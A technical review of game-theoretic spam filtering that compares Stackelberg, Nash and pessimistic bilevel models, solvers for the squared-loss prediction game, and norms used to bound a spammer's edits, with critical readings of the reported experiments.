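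The order of moves made little difference. The logistic Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter did not differ significantly in 50 of their 80 comparisons, and each won about half of the other 30. The Nash filter had the better record against filters that ignore the spammer, with no losses. The argument for the Stackelberg model over the Nash model therefore depends on the Stackelberg model's assumptions, which do not require a unique equilibrium and allow for a spammer who tests the filter.

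The changes a spammer is allowed to make seem to matter at least as much as his motive. Invar-SVM and the worst-case version both assume a zero-sum spammer, yet Invar-SVM beat the worst-case version 39 to 10, so the latter's poor record does not settle whether that assumption is wrong. Invar-SVM guarded against a spammer who rescales features in this experiment. In the 2012 experiments on the same collections, it guarded against deleted words and lost to the ordinary SVM.

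The amount of editing depended strongly on the penalty. With ρ₊₁ = 4, the logistic-loss spammer added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, while legitimate messages gained 1.4 words and lost 1.6. With ρ₊₁ = 64, the spammer added 7.1 and deleted 8.7, and legitimate messages did not change. Brückner and Scheffer chose the penalties by cross-validation on old mail, which gives almost no indication of the right value for ρ₊₁, according to the later Nash experiments.

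The linear version was by far the fastest of the game-based filters, as expected given its explicit formula for the edit. The advantage over ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, as it did with the Nash filters.

### When the spammer has several best responses

With the doubled weights and ρ₊₁ = 3, the zero-sum spammer has two equally good edits for the message with a score of 6. He can lower the score by 0.03, which gains him almost nothing but incurs almost no penalty. Or he can lower it by 11.97, and the penalty then cancels nearly all of the gain. But the learner's loss is much lower after the small edit (0.003) than after the large one (5.97).

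When the spammer has several best responses, the learner has to assume which one he will choose. The optimistic assumption is that he chooses the one that suits the learner most, and the pessimistic assumption is that he chooses the one that hurts it most. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) calls these the strong and weak Stackelberg games, respectively. The pessimistic assumption is the natural one for an opponent. Brückner and Scheffer build it into their definition, but it has no effect on their linear and logistic versions because the spammer has only one best response in them.

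Ties also make the learner's loss jump. The spammer barely changes a message that starts slightly above 6 but makes the large edit to one that starts slightly below. A tiny change in the weights can therefore raise the loss from 0.003 to 5.97, which makes gradient-based methods fail.

Many ties are harmless, however. If "free" and "offer" have the same weight, a spammer with no movement penalty doesn't care which of them he deletes. The score is the same either way, so the learner's loss is too. The choice between optimism and pessimism matters only if the tied responses give the learner different losses.

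#### A spammer who generates new mail

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop both convexity and uniqueness. Their spammer writes new messages instead of editing old ones. For each word he chooses a threshold β and a steepness α, and a random number v between 0 and 1, drawn in advance for each word and message, then sets the feature to

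(tanh(α(v − β)) + 1)/2

If α is large, this is close to 0 when v is below β and close to 1 when v is above it, so the word appears in a fraction of about 1 − β of the messages. The model therefore approximates real features that record whether a word is present, while keeping the spammer's choices continuous. The learner trains on the original mail and the generated spam together.

Benfield and colleagues use a single generated message to show that the best response is not unique. Replacing α with −α and β with 2v − β leaves every feature unchanged, so any best response can be turned into another. Both produce the same message and the same loss for the learner, so this non-uniqueness is harmless.

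The spammer's loss for spam is again log(1 + exp(z)), but it includes no penalty for changing his text. Every innocent word he adds and every suspicious word he removes lowers his loss. In the limit, he writes messages that contain all the words with negative weights and none with positive weights. Every response that approaches this limit gives the learner the same loss, so optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about his response again lead to the same result.

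In practice, the result depends on where the solver stops. Benfield and colleagues use the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which searches for a point where a set of derivatives is zero. At an exact solution, the derivatives of both players' costs with respect to the spammer's choices are zero whether the learner's cost is at a maximum or a minimum, so the equations do not distinguish pessimistic solutions from optimistic ones. They also start with α = 1,000, which makes the function above almost flat unless v is within about 0.01 of β. Most derivatives with respect to the spammer's choices are then close to zero at the start, so they do little to move the solver away from its initial values for those choices.

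This may explain why the results were highly sensitive to the starting value of β. The most reliable approach was to start from the word frequencies of a random sample of real training messages. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) obtained much more consistent results from 100 random starting points after limiting how much an edited message could differ from the original.

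The 2024 experiments used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. On each dataset, the filters were trained on the 2,000 earliest texts, with the 1,000 most common words in those texts as features, and tested on each later year. They were scored with P4, which treats the two classes symmetrically, so a filter cannot score well by blocking everything. The comparison included ordinary logistic regression and the 2011 Stackelberg model.

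On the emails, the new model was generally worse than logistic regression on mail up to 2001 and better on later mail. The experiments tested seven versions of the new model, with generated spam making up from 5% to 25% of the spam in the training set. In every year from 2003, at least one version beat the 2011 model. On the reviews, all seven lost to the 2011 model from 2004 to 2006 but beat it from 2012 to 2014. Comparing the best of seven versions with a single rival favours the new model, so the last three years of reviews are the strongest evidence for it. The smallest amounts of generated spam, 5% and 7.5%, worked best.

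We can learn little from these gains about which loss to use, because both models give the spammer a logistic loss. The models differ in what he may write, whether his changes are penalized, and how the solver searches.

### A faster method, and a comparison of two losses

The pessimistic problem really has three levels: the learner minimises its cost, assuming that the spammer picks the response that maximises it, among those that minimise his own. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, handle all three in a single loop. Let F be the learner's cost and f the spammer's. A response u is best for the spammer if no rival response v has a lower f. The method turns this condition into a penalty and works with the function

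F(w, u) − λ(f(w, u) − f(w, v)) + (σ/2)‖v‖² − σ u·v

At each step, the algorithm moves u uphill and v and w downhill along the gradient. λ slowly increases, which enforces the condition more strictly, while σ shrinks to zero. The σ terms make the solution for u and v unique, so that the learner's cost becomes a smooth function of w.

On an artificial problem with 100 variables and a known exact answer, the method took an average of 1.0 second to get close to that answer. Two versions of the earlier method in *AdaProx* (Guan, Sow and colleagues, 2025) took 4.1 and 87 seconds. Every method faced the same problem, so this result concerns only the solver.

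The method's convergence proof does not cover linear spam filters trained with the hinge or logistic loss. The proof requires the learner's loss to be strongly concave in the message the spammer sends in response, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some fixed amount. Both losses are convex in the message, so they never curve downwards.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless tried it on spam, with both players using either the hinge loss or cross-entropy (the logistic loss). They trained on one of four public email collections and tested on all four. They compared their method with an SQP solver for the 2011 model and with ordinary training that ignores the spammer. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four test collections.

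| Training set | New, hinge | New, logistic | SQP, hinge | SQP, logistic | Ordinary, hinge | Ordinary, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| TREC 2007 | 67.5 | 75.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| Enron | 75.9 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| LingSpam | 75.0 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 72.9 | 57.1 | 52.8 |

With both solvers, the hinge loss was more accurate after training on TREC 2006, and the logistic loss was more accurate after training on TREC 2007 and Enron. LingSpam was the only training set for which the more accurate loss depended on the solver. The choice of loss therefore seems to have a real effect, but which loss is more accurate varies with the training data.

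With the logistic loss, the two solvers were never more than 1.2 percentage points apart. With the hinge loss, the new method was ahead on all four training sets, by as much as 10.4 points. The two methods also used different movement penalties, so this lead can't be credited to the solver alone. The SQP version penalised changes to any feature, which gives the spammer a unique best response. The new method penalised only changes along the 100 main directions of variation in the mail, so the spammer could move freely in all others. A spammer with a logistic loss always gains a little by going further, but one with a hinge loss gains nothing more once his message passes with a margin of 1, so many responses can be tied for best. The pessimistic assumption can matter when there are ties, since the learner's loss keeps growing as the score of a spam message falls.

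Anticipating the spammer improved the average accuracy in every row, but the test measured how well a filter trained on one collection worked on another, with no spammers responding to the filters. Spam makes up about two thirds of the TREC collections but only 17% of LingSpam. Ordinary logistic regression trained on TREC 2007 scored 17.3% on LingSpam, which means it blocked nearly everything. When trained on LingSpam, it scored 34.5% on TREC 2006, where 34% of the mail is legitimate, so it let nearly everything through. Adjusting the threshold might have fixed much of this without any model of the spammer.

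## Why is the squared-loss game easier to solve exactly?

When the learner commits first and both players have squared losses, the spammer's best edit has a simple formula, and the learner can find the filter with the lowest possible loss. If the spammer has a logistic loss instead, no formula gives the spammer's edits, and the learner's solver may stop at a filter that is only locally optimal.

### The spammer's best response

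Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh studied this version of the game in 2020, in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*. In their model, the sender of each message has a target score t for it. He sees the weights w and changes x to the vector x̂ that minimises

(w·x̂ − t)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²

where a larger γ makes editing more expensive. Let s = w·x̂ be the score after the edit. Setting the gradient to zero gives x̂ − x = −(s − t)w/γ, so the edit is again a multiple of the weights. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

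s − w·x = −κ(s − t), with κ = ‖w‖²/γ

This equation is linear in s because the slope of a squared loss is linear, and its solution is

s = (γ w·x + t‖w‖²)/(γ + ‖w‖²) = (w·x + κt)/(1 + κ)

The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the target. As the learner's weights grow, κ grows and the average moves towards the target, because the sender can change the score with smaller edits. Like Brückner and Scheffer's reduction, the formula allows negative word counts.

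### A spammer with a target score

Suppose γ = 1, the weight vector has length 1 and the target is −1. The squared-loss spammer moves every score halfway to −1. The table compares him with a logistic spammer, who minimises log(1 + exp(score)) + ½‖x̂ − x‖². Halving the squared-loss spammer's whole cost does not change his best edit, and it gives him the same movement penalty, ½‖x̂ − x‖².

| Original score | After edit, squared loss | After edit, logistic loss |
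|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.23 |
| −3 | −2 | −3.05 |

The message with a score of −3 already passes the filter. The squared-loss spammer still accepts a penalty to raise its score to −2, because his loss is lowest at exactly −1. The logistic spammer instead lowers the score slightly.

The squared-loss spammer also makes his largest edits to the messages least likely to get through. He lowers a score of 10 by 5.5, and the filter still blocks the message. The logistic spammer never lowers a score by more than κ, which is 1 here. Near the boundary, the squared-loss spammer gets a message through if its original score is below κ, while the logistic spammer succeeds only if the score is below κ/2.

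A learner who trains against the squared-loss spammer therefore expects obvious spam to be heavily disguised, and spam that already gets through to move back towards the boundary, where it is easier to catch. The model suits people who want a particular number, such as a seller with a price in mind, better than it suits spammers, who are content with any score below zero.

A lower target removes the drift but not the unnecessary editing. With t = −10 and γ = 5.5, a score of 3 still moves to 1, but a score of −3 now falls to −4.08. If the target goes to minus infinity and γ grows in proportion, every score falls by the same amount, as with the linear-loss spammer.

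### The learner's problem

The learner minimises the sum over the training messages of

((w·x + κt)/(1 + κ) − y)²

The model has no separate penalty on the weights, but large weights are still a disadvantage because they pull the scores towards the senders' targets.

With labels of −1 and +1 and a target of −1 for every sender, a legitimate message has zero loss after the edit if its original score is −1, and a spam message has zero loss if its original score is 1 + 2κ. In the table, κ is 1, so that spam score is 3.

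Because κ depends on ‖w‖², each term is the square of a ratio of two quadratic functions of the weights, and the sum is generally not convex. One example is a game with a single feature and γ = 1, in which a spam message has the value 5 and a legitimate message has the value −5 (the feature is centred, so it can be negative).

| Weight | 0 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 4.35 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
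| Total loss | 2 | 0.003 | 5.03 | 1.82 | close to 4 |

The best weight is 0.21, but the loss has a second local minimum at 4.35. If the learner starts at 2 and uses gradient descent with small steps, it ends at 4.35 with a loss of 1.82.

### Bisection on the lowest loss

Bishop and colleagues first treat κ as a separate variable, linked to the weights by κ = ‖w‖²/γ. The total loss is then N/D, where N is quadratic in w and κ, and D = (1 + κ)².

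Next they guess a value q for the lowest loss and minimise N − qD. If the minimum is negative, some filter has a loss below q, so the guess was too high; if it is positive, the guess was too low. The search starts between 0 and the sum of the squared labels, which is the loss when all weights are zero, and each guess halves the interval. In the example, the search starts between 0 and 2. The first guess, 1, is too high because the weight 0.21 gives a loss of 0.003, so the search continues between 0 and 1.

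Minimising N − qD is still a non-convex problem, because the equation linking κ to the weights describes a curved surface. To deal with this, Bishop and colleagues use the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions. Suppose that N − qD is at least some number τ wherever the equation holds. By the lemma, there is then a multiplier λ for which

N − qD + λ(‖w‖²/γ − κ) ≥ τ

for every w and every κ, whether or not the equation holds. The learner can therefore look for the largest τ for which such a λ exists. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. With n features, the matrix here has n + 2 rows.

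The method finds the lowest loss to within ε in at most log₂(2Y/ε) guesses, where Y is the sum of the squared labels. With 2,000 messages labelled −1 or +1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is at most 32 guesses, each of which requires solving a semidefinite program. A standard solver takes many iterations per program, and the work in each iteration grows as n³.

Bishop and colleagues tested the method on 1,338 records of medical costs with seven features, and on a set of red wines. They compared it with ridge regression and a local solver for Brückner and Scheffer's formulation, and in some experiments the method halved the mean squared error. In the paper's published NeurIPS 2020 reviews, one reviewer called the local solver's results "suspiciously bad" and asked whether the authors had tuned it properly. The reviewer later wrote that the authors' response had settled this concern, but remained unsure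 how significant the results were.

### A single conic program

The bisection turns out to be unnecessary. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the guess q becomes one of the variables. The lowest loss is the largest q for which no filter makes N − qD negative. By the S-lemma, this is the largest q for which some λ satisfies

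N − qD + λ(‖w‖²/γ − κ) ≥ 0 for every w and κ

q and λ enter this condition linearly, so a single semidefinite program finds both at once. That program is about the same size as each of the roughly 30 that bisection needed in the paper's tests.

Wang and colleagues then simplify the program further. A suitable change of coordinates makes the matrix diagonal except for its last row and column. The condition on the whole matrix then splits into n + 1 small conditions, which together form a second-order cone program. The work per iteration grows with n instead of n³. The change of coordinates requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with n + 1 rows, but the learner computes them only once.

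On an artificial problem with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program took 178 seconds, and the cone program took 0.37 seconds. The paper's headline speed-up of more than 20,000 times comes from this comparison, which leaves out the 0.41 seconds spent computing eigenvalues. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times, which still makes the method practical for much larger problems.

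### Least squares on a sphere

For tens of thousands of features, computing the eigenvalues becomes the slowest step. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it by replacing the weights with a vector p and a number h:

p = 2w/(√γ(1 + κ)) and h = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

Since ‖w‖² = γκ, the squared length of p is 4κ/(1 + κ)². Adding h² gives exactly 1, so every filter corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The filter with all weights zero is at the south pole, where h = −1, and filters with ever larger weights approach the north pole. In the new coordinates, the score after the edit is

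s = ½(√γ p·x + (1 + h)t)

This is linear in p and h and no longer contains a fraction. The learner's loss is now an ordinary least-squares loss, which is convex, and the only remaining difficulty is that the solution must lie on the sphere.

In the example with two messages, p is a single number and the sphere is a circle. The total loss is

12.5p² − 10p + 0.5h² + h + 2.5, with p² + h² = 1

The squared loss still has two local minima on the circle, at about (0.40, −0.92) and (0.44, 0.90), but there is now a simple way to tell which is global. Adding λ(p² + h² − 1) to the loss doesn't change its value on the circle. At the first point, the gradient of the combined function is zero when λ is about 0.045. The coefficients of p² and h² are then 12.545 and 0.545, so the function is convex and the point is its minimum over the whole plane. Therefore, no other point on the circle can have a lower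 loss. At the second point, λ must be about −1.06 for the gradient to be zero. The coefficient of h² is then −0.56, so the function is not convex and the same argument doesn't apply.

The same test works for any number of features. No filter matches the sphere's north pole, so if the loss is lowest only there, the learner has no best filter. With labels of −1 and +1 and targets of −1, this cannot happen when more than a quarter of the mail is spam. At the north pole, every score equals −1, which gives each spam message a loss of 4 and each legitimate message a loss of 0. The zero filter gives every message a loss of 1, so its total loss is lower.

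Wang and colleagues find the minimum mainly with a Lanczos method, which solves the problem within a small set of directions, adds a direction and repeats. Adding a direction requires multiplying the data matrix and its transpose by a vector, which takes work proportional to the number of nonzero entries. This makes the method much faster on text, where most word counts are zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total work to get within ε of the lowest loss is proportional to the number of nonzero entries divided by √ε. The paper also tests a Newton method on the sphere, which isn't guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

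The largest speed-up was on an artificial problem with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, with only one entry in 10,000 nonzero. The cone program took 991 seconds, including 912 seconds computing eigenvalues, while the Lanczos method took 0.037 seconds.

#### Why other losses do not fit

The change of coordinates makes the edited scores linear for any learner's loss, but if the spammer has the logistic loss, the scores are no longer linear in these coordinates. The test for a global minimum relies on the learner's loss being quadratic, so the guarantee would not hold for a learner with a logistic loss.

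Such games need more general methods. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) approximate the attacker's best response with a fixed number of gradient steps and calculate how the result depends on the defender's choice. One version is fast but uses more memory because it stores every step. The other stores only the latest step but gets slower as the attacker's choice gets more dimensions. Both versions assume that the attacker has a unique best response, and both can stop at a local optimum because the defender also follows gradients.

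### The 2026 method

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* starts from the same problem on the sphere but keeps two copies of the solution. In each round, the algorithm moves the first copy to reduce the loss while staying near the second. It then moves the second copy to the nearest suitable point on the sphere, which only requires dividing a vector by its length. A correction term accumulates the difference between the copies and pushes them together.

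Updating the first copy means solving a system of linear equations with the same matrix in every round. The algorithm factorises this matrix once into two triangular matrices, then solves each round's system with two quick substitutions. For dense data, the factorisation takes about n³/3 operations, and each round takes a number of operations proportional to n². Both steps can take far fewer operations when the data are sparse.

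The proof that the method finds the global minimum has a gap. It shows that the algorithm approaches points where the loss has no slope along the sphere, then assumes every such point is a global minimum. The weight 4.35 in the example is such a point but not a global minimum. If the penalty for differences between the copies is above about 2.1, the algorithm never leaves this point when it starts there with the matching correction term. In six tests on real data, though, the method's loss was always within 0.01% of the cone program's.

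The table shows the times, in seconds, that the three papers report for dense artificial data with 1,000 examples, 2,000 features and γ = 0.01. All times for the cone program include computing the eigenvalues.

| Method | 2021 paper | 2022 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 7,496 | – | – |
| Single semidefinite program | 178 | – | – |
| Cone program | 0.78 | 2.44 | 0.47 |
| Newton method on the sphere | – | 2.09 | – |
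| Lanczos method on the sphere | – | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2026 method | – | – | 0.25 |

The new method is faster than the Lanczos method on very sparse data with more features than examples. With 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, it took 0.68 seconds, while the Lanczos method took 1.35 seconds. With 90,000 examples and the same number of features, the Lanczos method was faster, taking 2.78 seconds compared with 8.97 for the new method.

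Even the first of these results is doubtful evidence of progress. The 2022 paper reports that the Lanczos method took 0.037 seconds on a problem of the same size and sparsity, 36 times as fast as in the 2026 paper and 18 times as fast as the new method. A slower computer in the 2026 tests cannot explain this, since the cone program ran almost three times as fast in them. The difference probably comes from the software or its settings.

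### Every test is a regression task

None of these four papers tests its method on spam or on any other classification problem. Bishop and colleagues say explicitly that they study linear regression and not binary classification. The artificial data have continuous outcomes, and so do the real datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Outcome | Data provider's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 | 11 | quality score | at least 6, or at least 8 |
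| Insurance | 1,338 | 7 | medical costs | 100 or 300 lower |
| Residential buildings | 372 | 107 | sale price | 20 or 40 higher |
| Blog posts | 52,397 | 281 | number of comments | 5 or 10 fewer (2021), 5 or 10 more (2022) |

The algorithms would run unchanged on labels of −1 and +1, but the papers report squared errors and running times, so we don't know how many messages the resulting filters would misclassify. A filter with the lowest possible squared loss against this spammer may still do poorly against one who behaves differently.

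Li and Liu's theoretical result has a similar limitation. In *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, they prove that the weights found on the sphere converge to the true weights as the number of examples grows. They assume that the features and targets are independent and normally distributed, and that each label equals the edited score under the true weights, plus noise. Spam labels don't fit this assumption, because a spam message is still spam after it is edited.

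#### A pessimistic model for regression

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) also uses squared losses for both players, but it replaces the movement penalty with a requirement that the cosine of the angle between the old and new feature vectors be at least δ. The adversary can then have many best responses, and the learner pessimistically assumes he picks the one worst for the learner.

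The tests involved predicting wine quality and the prices of 414 houses. The model trained on ordinary data plus a few examples that the adversary could alter. In the test data, simulated adversaries altered some examples to raise the predictions by two standard deviations. The model's error was lowest with δ = 0.95 and one alterable example for wine or two for houses. At those settings it beat ordinary regression and a regression version of Brückner and Scheffer's model. With many alterable examples, its error rose to about that of ordinary regression. The comparison favours the new model because those settings were the ones, out of many, that gave the lowest error on the test data. The simulated adversaries also attacked a fixed initial model instead of the one under test.

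The pessimistic assumption has no effect here for any δ above zero. The permitted feature vectors then form a convex cone, so their scores form an interval, and only one score is closest to the adversary's target. All of the adversary's best responses have that score and give the learner the same loss. The limit set by δ is also weaker than it looks because it restricts only the feature vector's direction, not its length. If the original prediction and the target are both positive, the adversary can hit the target exactly by multiplying every feature by the same number, however strict δ is.

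## Which perturbation set describes a spammer?

Every model so far has to limit or penalize the spammer's edits, and most use whichever norm makes the mathematics easiest. A real spammer is limited by the need to keep a message that still sells something. How well a norm describes this limit depends on the features it measures.

### What each norm allows

Many spam filters record only whether a message contains a word, so each feature is 1 or 0. If a spammer adds or removes k words, the edit δ has k entries of ±1 and zeros elsewhere. Its ℓ1 norm is k, and its ℓ2 norm is √k, so the squared ℓ2 norm is also k. Its ℓ∞ norm is 1 however many words change. The number of nonzero entries, written ℓ0, is also k, although ℓ0 is not a true norm because doubling δ leaves it unchanged.

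A norm ball also contains fractional edits, and these differ from norm to norm. Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of 3, "offer" and "click" weights of 1, and "meeting" and "agenda" weights of −1. A spam message with "free", "offer" and "click" scores 5. The table compares the lowest score the spammer can reach by changing whole words with the lowest score anywhere in the ball.

| Budget | Whole-word edits allowed | Lowest score, whole words | Lowest score, ball | Worst point in the ball |
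|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm 2 | any two words | 1 | −1 | "free" at −1, the rest unchanged |
| ℓ2 norm √2 | any two words | 1 | −0.10 | "free" at −0.18, "offer" and "click" at 0.61, "meeting" and "agenda" at 0.39 |
| ℓ∞ norm 0.8 | none | 5 | −0.6 | "free", "offer" and "click" at 0.2, "meeting" and "agenda" at 0.8 |
| ℓ∞ norm 1 | all | −2 | −2 | only "meeting" and "agenda" |

For every budget except the ℓ∞ budget of 1, the ball contains a point that passes the filter, although no message within the budget does. The ball includes points that no message can match, such as one where "free" appears minus one times. The ℓ∞ norm fits word presence worst because it lets a spammer change either no words or all of them. It suits features that an adversary can change slightly all at once, such as the pixels of an image.

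Requiring every feature to stay between 0 and 1 completely fixes the ℓ1 ball. A linear score is lowest at a corner of the permitted set, and with a whole-number budget k, every corner is a message in which each word is either present or absent. The spammer can then lower the score by at most the sum of the k largest weights they can exploit (3 + 1 = 4 in the example), rather than k times the largest weight (6). The same requirement only partly fixes the ℓ2 ball, because the spammer can still remove "free" and change the other four words by half each, which lowers the score to 0.

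In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) recommend the ℓ1 norm when attackers find it easier to change a few features a lot than to change most features slightly, and the ℓ2 norm otherwise. They measure a spam filter's security by the average number of words a spammer must change to get through. In the example, the spammer must change four words, because the best three changes only bring the score to 0. The nearest point in ℓ2 distance with a score of 0 is x − (5/‖w‖²)w, and its squared distance from x is 25/13 ≈ 1.9. Reading that figure as a word count would wrongly suggest that two changes are enough.

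Counting changed features is also different from counting changes to the text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a test of text-message filters, lets the attacker change at most one character in each of 500 common spam keywords. If a message contains ten of these keywords, changing one character in each can remove ten features from a word-presence filter's input. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) give guarantees in terms of edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If "free" occurs five times, misspelling it everywhere takes five edits but changes one feature. Replacing the only "free" in a message with "meeting" is one word substitution but changes two features.

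### Penalty or hard budget?

For one message and one fixed filter, a penalty and a hard budget can produce the same edit. Suppose δ* is the spammer's best edit under a penalty that grows with length. No edit of the same length or shorter can give him a lower loss, or he would have preferred it. So δ* is also his best edit under a hard budget equal to its length. Conversely, if his loss is convex, a given budget has a matching penalty.

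However, the matching budget differs from message to message. For the spammer with a logistic loss from the leader–follower game, with weights (2, 1, −2) and ρ₊₁ = 3, the length of the edit is the drop in score divided by ‖w‖₂ = 3. This length is 0.96 for a message that starts with a score of 6, 0.71 for one that starts at 3, and 0.04 for one that starts at −3. With a common budget of 0.96, he would edit the message that starts at −3 just as much as the others, even though it already passes.

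The matching budget also changes with the filter. When both players move at once, the equilibrium stays the same if each message's budget equals the length of its edit there, because neither player gains a reason to switch. But the budget's dependence on the filter matters when the learner moves first. In the example where a message's feature starts at 4.5, the learner moved first and chose a weight of 1.52, and the spammer cut the feature to 3.0. If a hard budget of 1.5 replaced the spammer's penalty, the learner would choose 1.72, because a larger weight would no longer provoke a larger edit.

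Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, combine the two ideas. Their spammer looks for the message closest to his original that passes the filter. If reaching it takes more changes than his budget allows, he gives up and sends the original. With a budget of two words, he would leave the message in the table above unaltered, whereas a spammer who wants the lowest score would change two words even though the message would still be blocked. They also limit the number of test messages he can send, since each test requires sending a real batch of email.

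### How studies have set the limit

Invar-SVM's limit is the simplest to interpret: the spammer can delete up to 25 words per message. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer chose this number by testing different values on held-out mail. The simulated spammer deleted an average of 23.9 to 24.8 words per message in the four email collections. The same limit applies to a long newsletter and a 30-word message, although 25 deletions would remove most of the shorter one.

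The ℓ2 penalties in the prediction games are harder to translate into edits to a message. In the experiments, the penalty applies to a message's position along the principal components of the training mail, and a step in that space can change thousands of words by small fractions. Brückner and Scheffer therefore measured the edits a spammer made under the penalty when the spammer had a logistic loss and could see the filter. The table gives the averages per spam message.

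| Penalty ρ₊₁ | Words added | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The paper describes the number of edits as inversely proportional to the penalty, but increasing the penalty 256-fold reduces the edits only about 19-fold. Most of the reduction comes at high penalties. Raising the penalty from 4 to 64 only halves the edits, probably because a spammer facing a weak penalty already gets most of his mail through and has little to gain from further changes.

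These averages may not count whole words. The formula in the 2012 paper adds up the changes in all the word features, so a hundred changes of 0.01 count as one word. This affects the penalty because an edit that changes 32.2 whole words has a squared ℓ2 length of 32.2, while one that spreads the same total over 3,220 words at 0.01 each has a squared length of 0.32.

The same penalty produces very different amounts of editing on different email collections. With ρ₊₁ = 8, the data generator in Nash logistic regression made changes equivalent to 53.7 words per spam message on the ESP collection, 35.5 on the private mail, 26.4 on TREC 2007 and 19.5 on the mailing lists. A penalty that seems right for one provider may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

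The Nash experiments also showed why the spammer's penalty is hard to estimate from old mail. Brückner and colleagues trained on 400 of the 2,000 oldest emails in each collection, tuned on 400 of the next 2,000, and tested on everything later. The learner's penalty, ρ₋₁, was fairly easy to estimate this way. The spammer's penalty mattered much more on the test mail than on the tuning mail, because the two were still too different. Collecting more old mail might not help, because it wouldn't include the spam that spammers will write in response to a new filter.

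Zhang and colleagues test each filter against every budget from 0 to 20 changed words, instead of choosing one, and measure how quickly its detection rate falls. To decide how much protection to build in, they limit how much spam detection the filter may lose when there is no attack to 1 percentage point, measured with 1% of legitimate mail blocked. They then choose the setting that gives security the most weight within that limit. An operator can judge such a limit more easily than the value of ρ₊₁.

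### Swapping one word for another

Deleting "money" from a message may ruin the sales pitch, but replacing it with "cash" does not. An ordinary ℓ1 budget counts the replacement as two changed features if the filter knows both words, and a weighted one may put a large weight on removing "money". Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable words, such as synonyms or misspellings that differ in a few letters, into classes. In their cost function, a swap within a class adds nothing, while deleting a word without a substitute adds its full weight. On email from the Enron corpus, this greatly reduced the total needed for evasion, and larger classes reduced it further.

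Swaps are particularly damaging to filters that use few words. Designers often drop features to save computing time and avoid overfitting, so if "money" and "cash" carry similar information, they may keep only one. If the full filter gives each word a weight of 2, replacing "money" with "cash" leaves the score unchanged, but the same swap lowers the score by 2 if the filter has dropped "cash".

Small vocabularies also help a spammer who only deletes words. To bring a score of 6 down to 0, he has to delete six words if each has weight 1, but only two if each has weight 3.

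Li and Vorobeychik tested naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network, using between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron mail. The number of words that gave the fewest errors tended to be higher under attack than without one. Zhang and colleagues kept between 100 and 400 of 500 words from TREC 2007, choosing them either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and security. The resulting filters did not differ significantly without an attack, but choosing for both was always significantly better under attack, even when the attacker had to work from a substitute filter trained on 500 messages.

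One simple defence is to merge each class of interchangeable words into one feature, so that swapping them has no effect. On the Enron mail, this often beat Brückner and Scheffer's models with linear and logistic losses, but it did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection. Li and Vorobeychik's second defence trains the filter against simulated evasion, and the training also determines how many words the filter uses. This defence beat every other method they tested, and the filter used more words when the adversary could send more test messages. The comparison favours this method because the test adversary used the same kind of search as the one in training.

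### Limiting the change in meaning

A spammer can rewrite a whole sentence without changing its meaning. To allow for this, Benfield and colleagues' 2025 paper on restricted data manipulation represents each message as an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the text. Messages with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. As in their regression model, the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings must stay at or above a threshold.

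The paper's example is a message warning that the reader's account "has been compromised" and asking for a click. A rewording that says the account "is in danger" has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, and a string of meaningless letters has a similarity of 0.735. The spammer's loss is 0.869 for the rewording and 0.443 for the nonsense, so without a limit he would send the nonsense. A similarity threshold of 0.9 rules that out. However, by the paper's loss formula, 0.869 corresponds to a 58% probability of spam, so a filter with the usual threshold of 50% would still block the rewording, although the paper describes it as evading detection.

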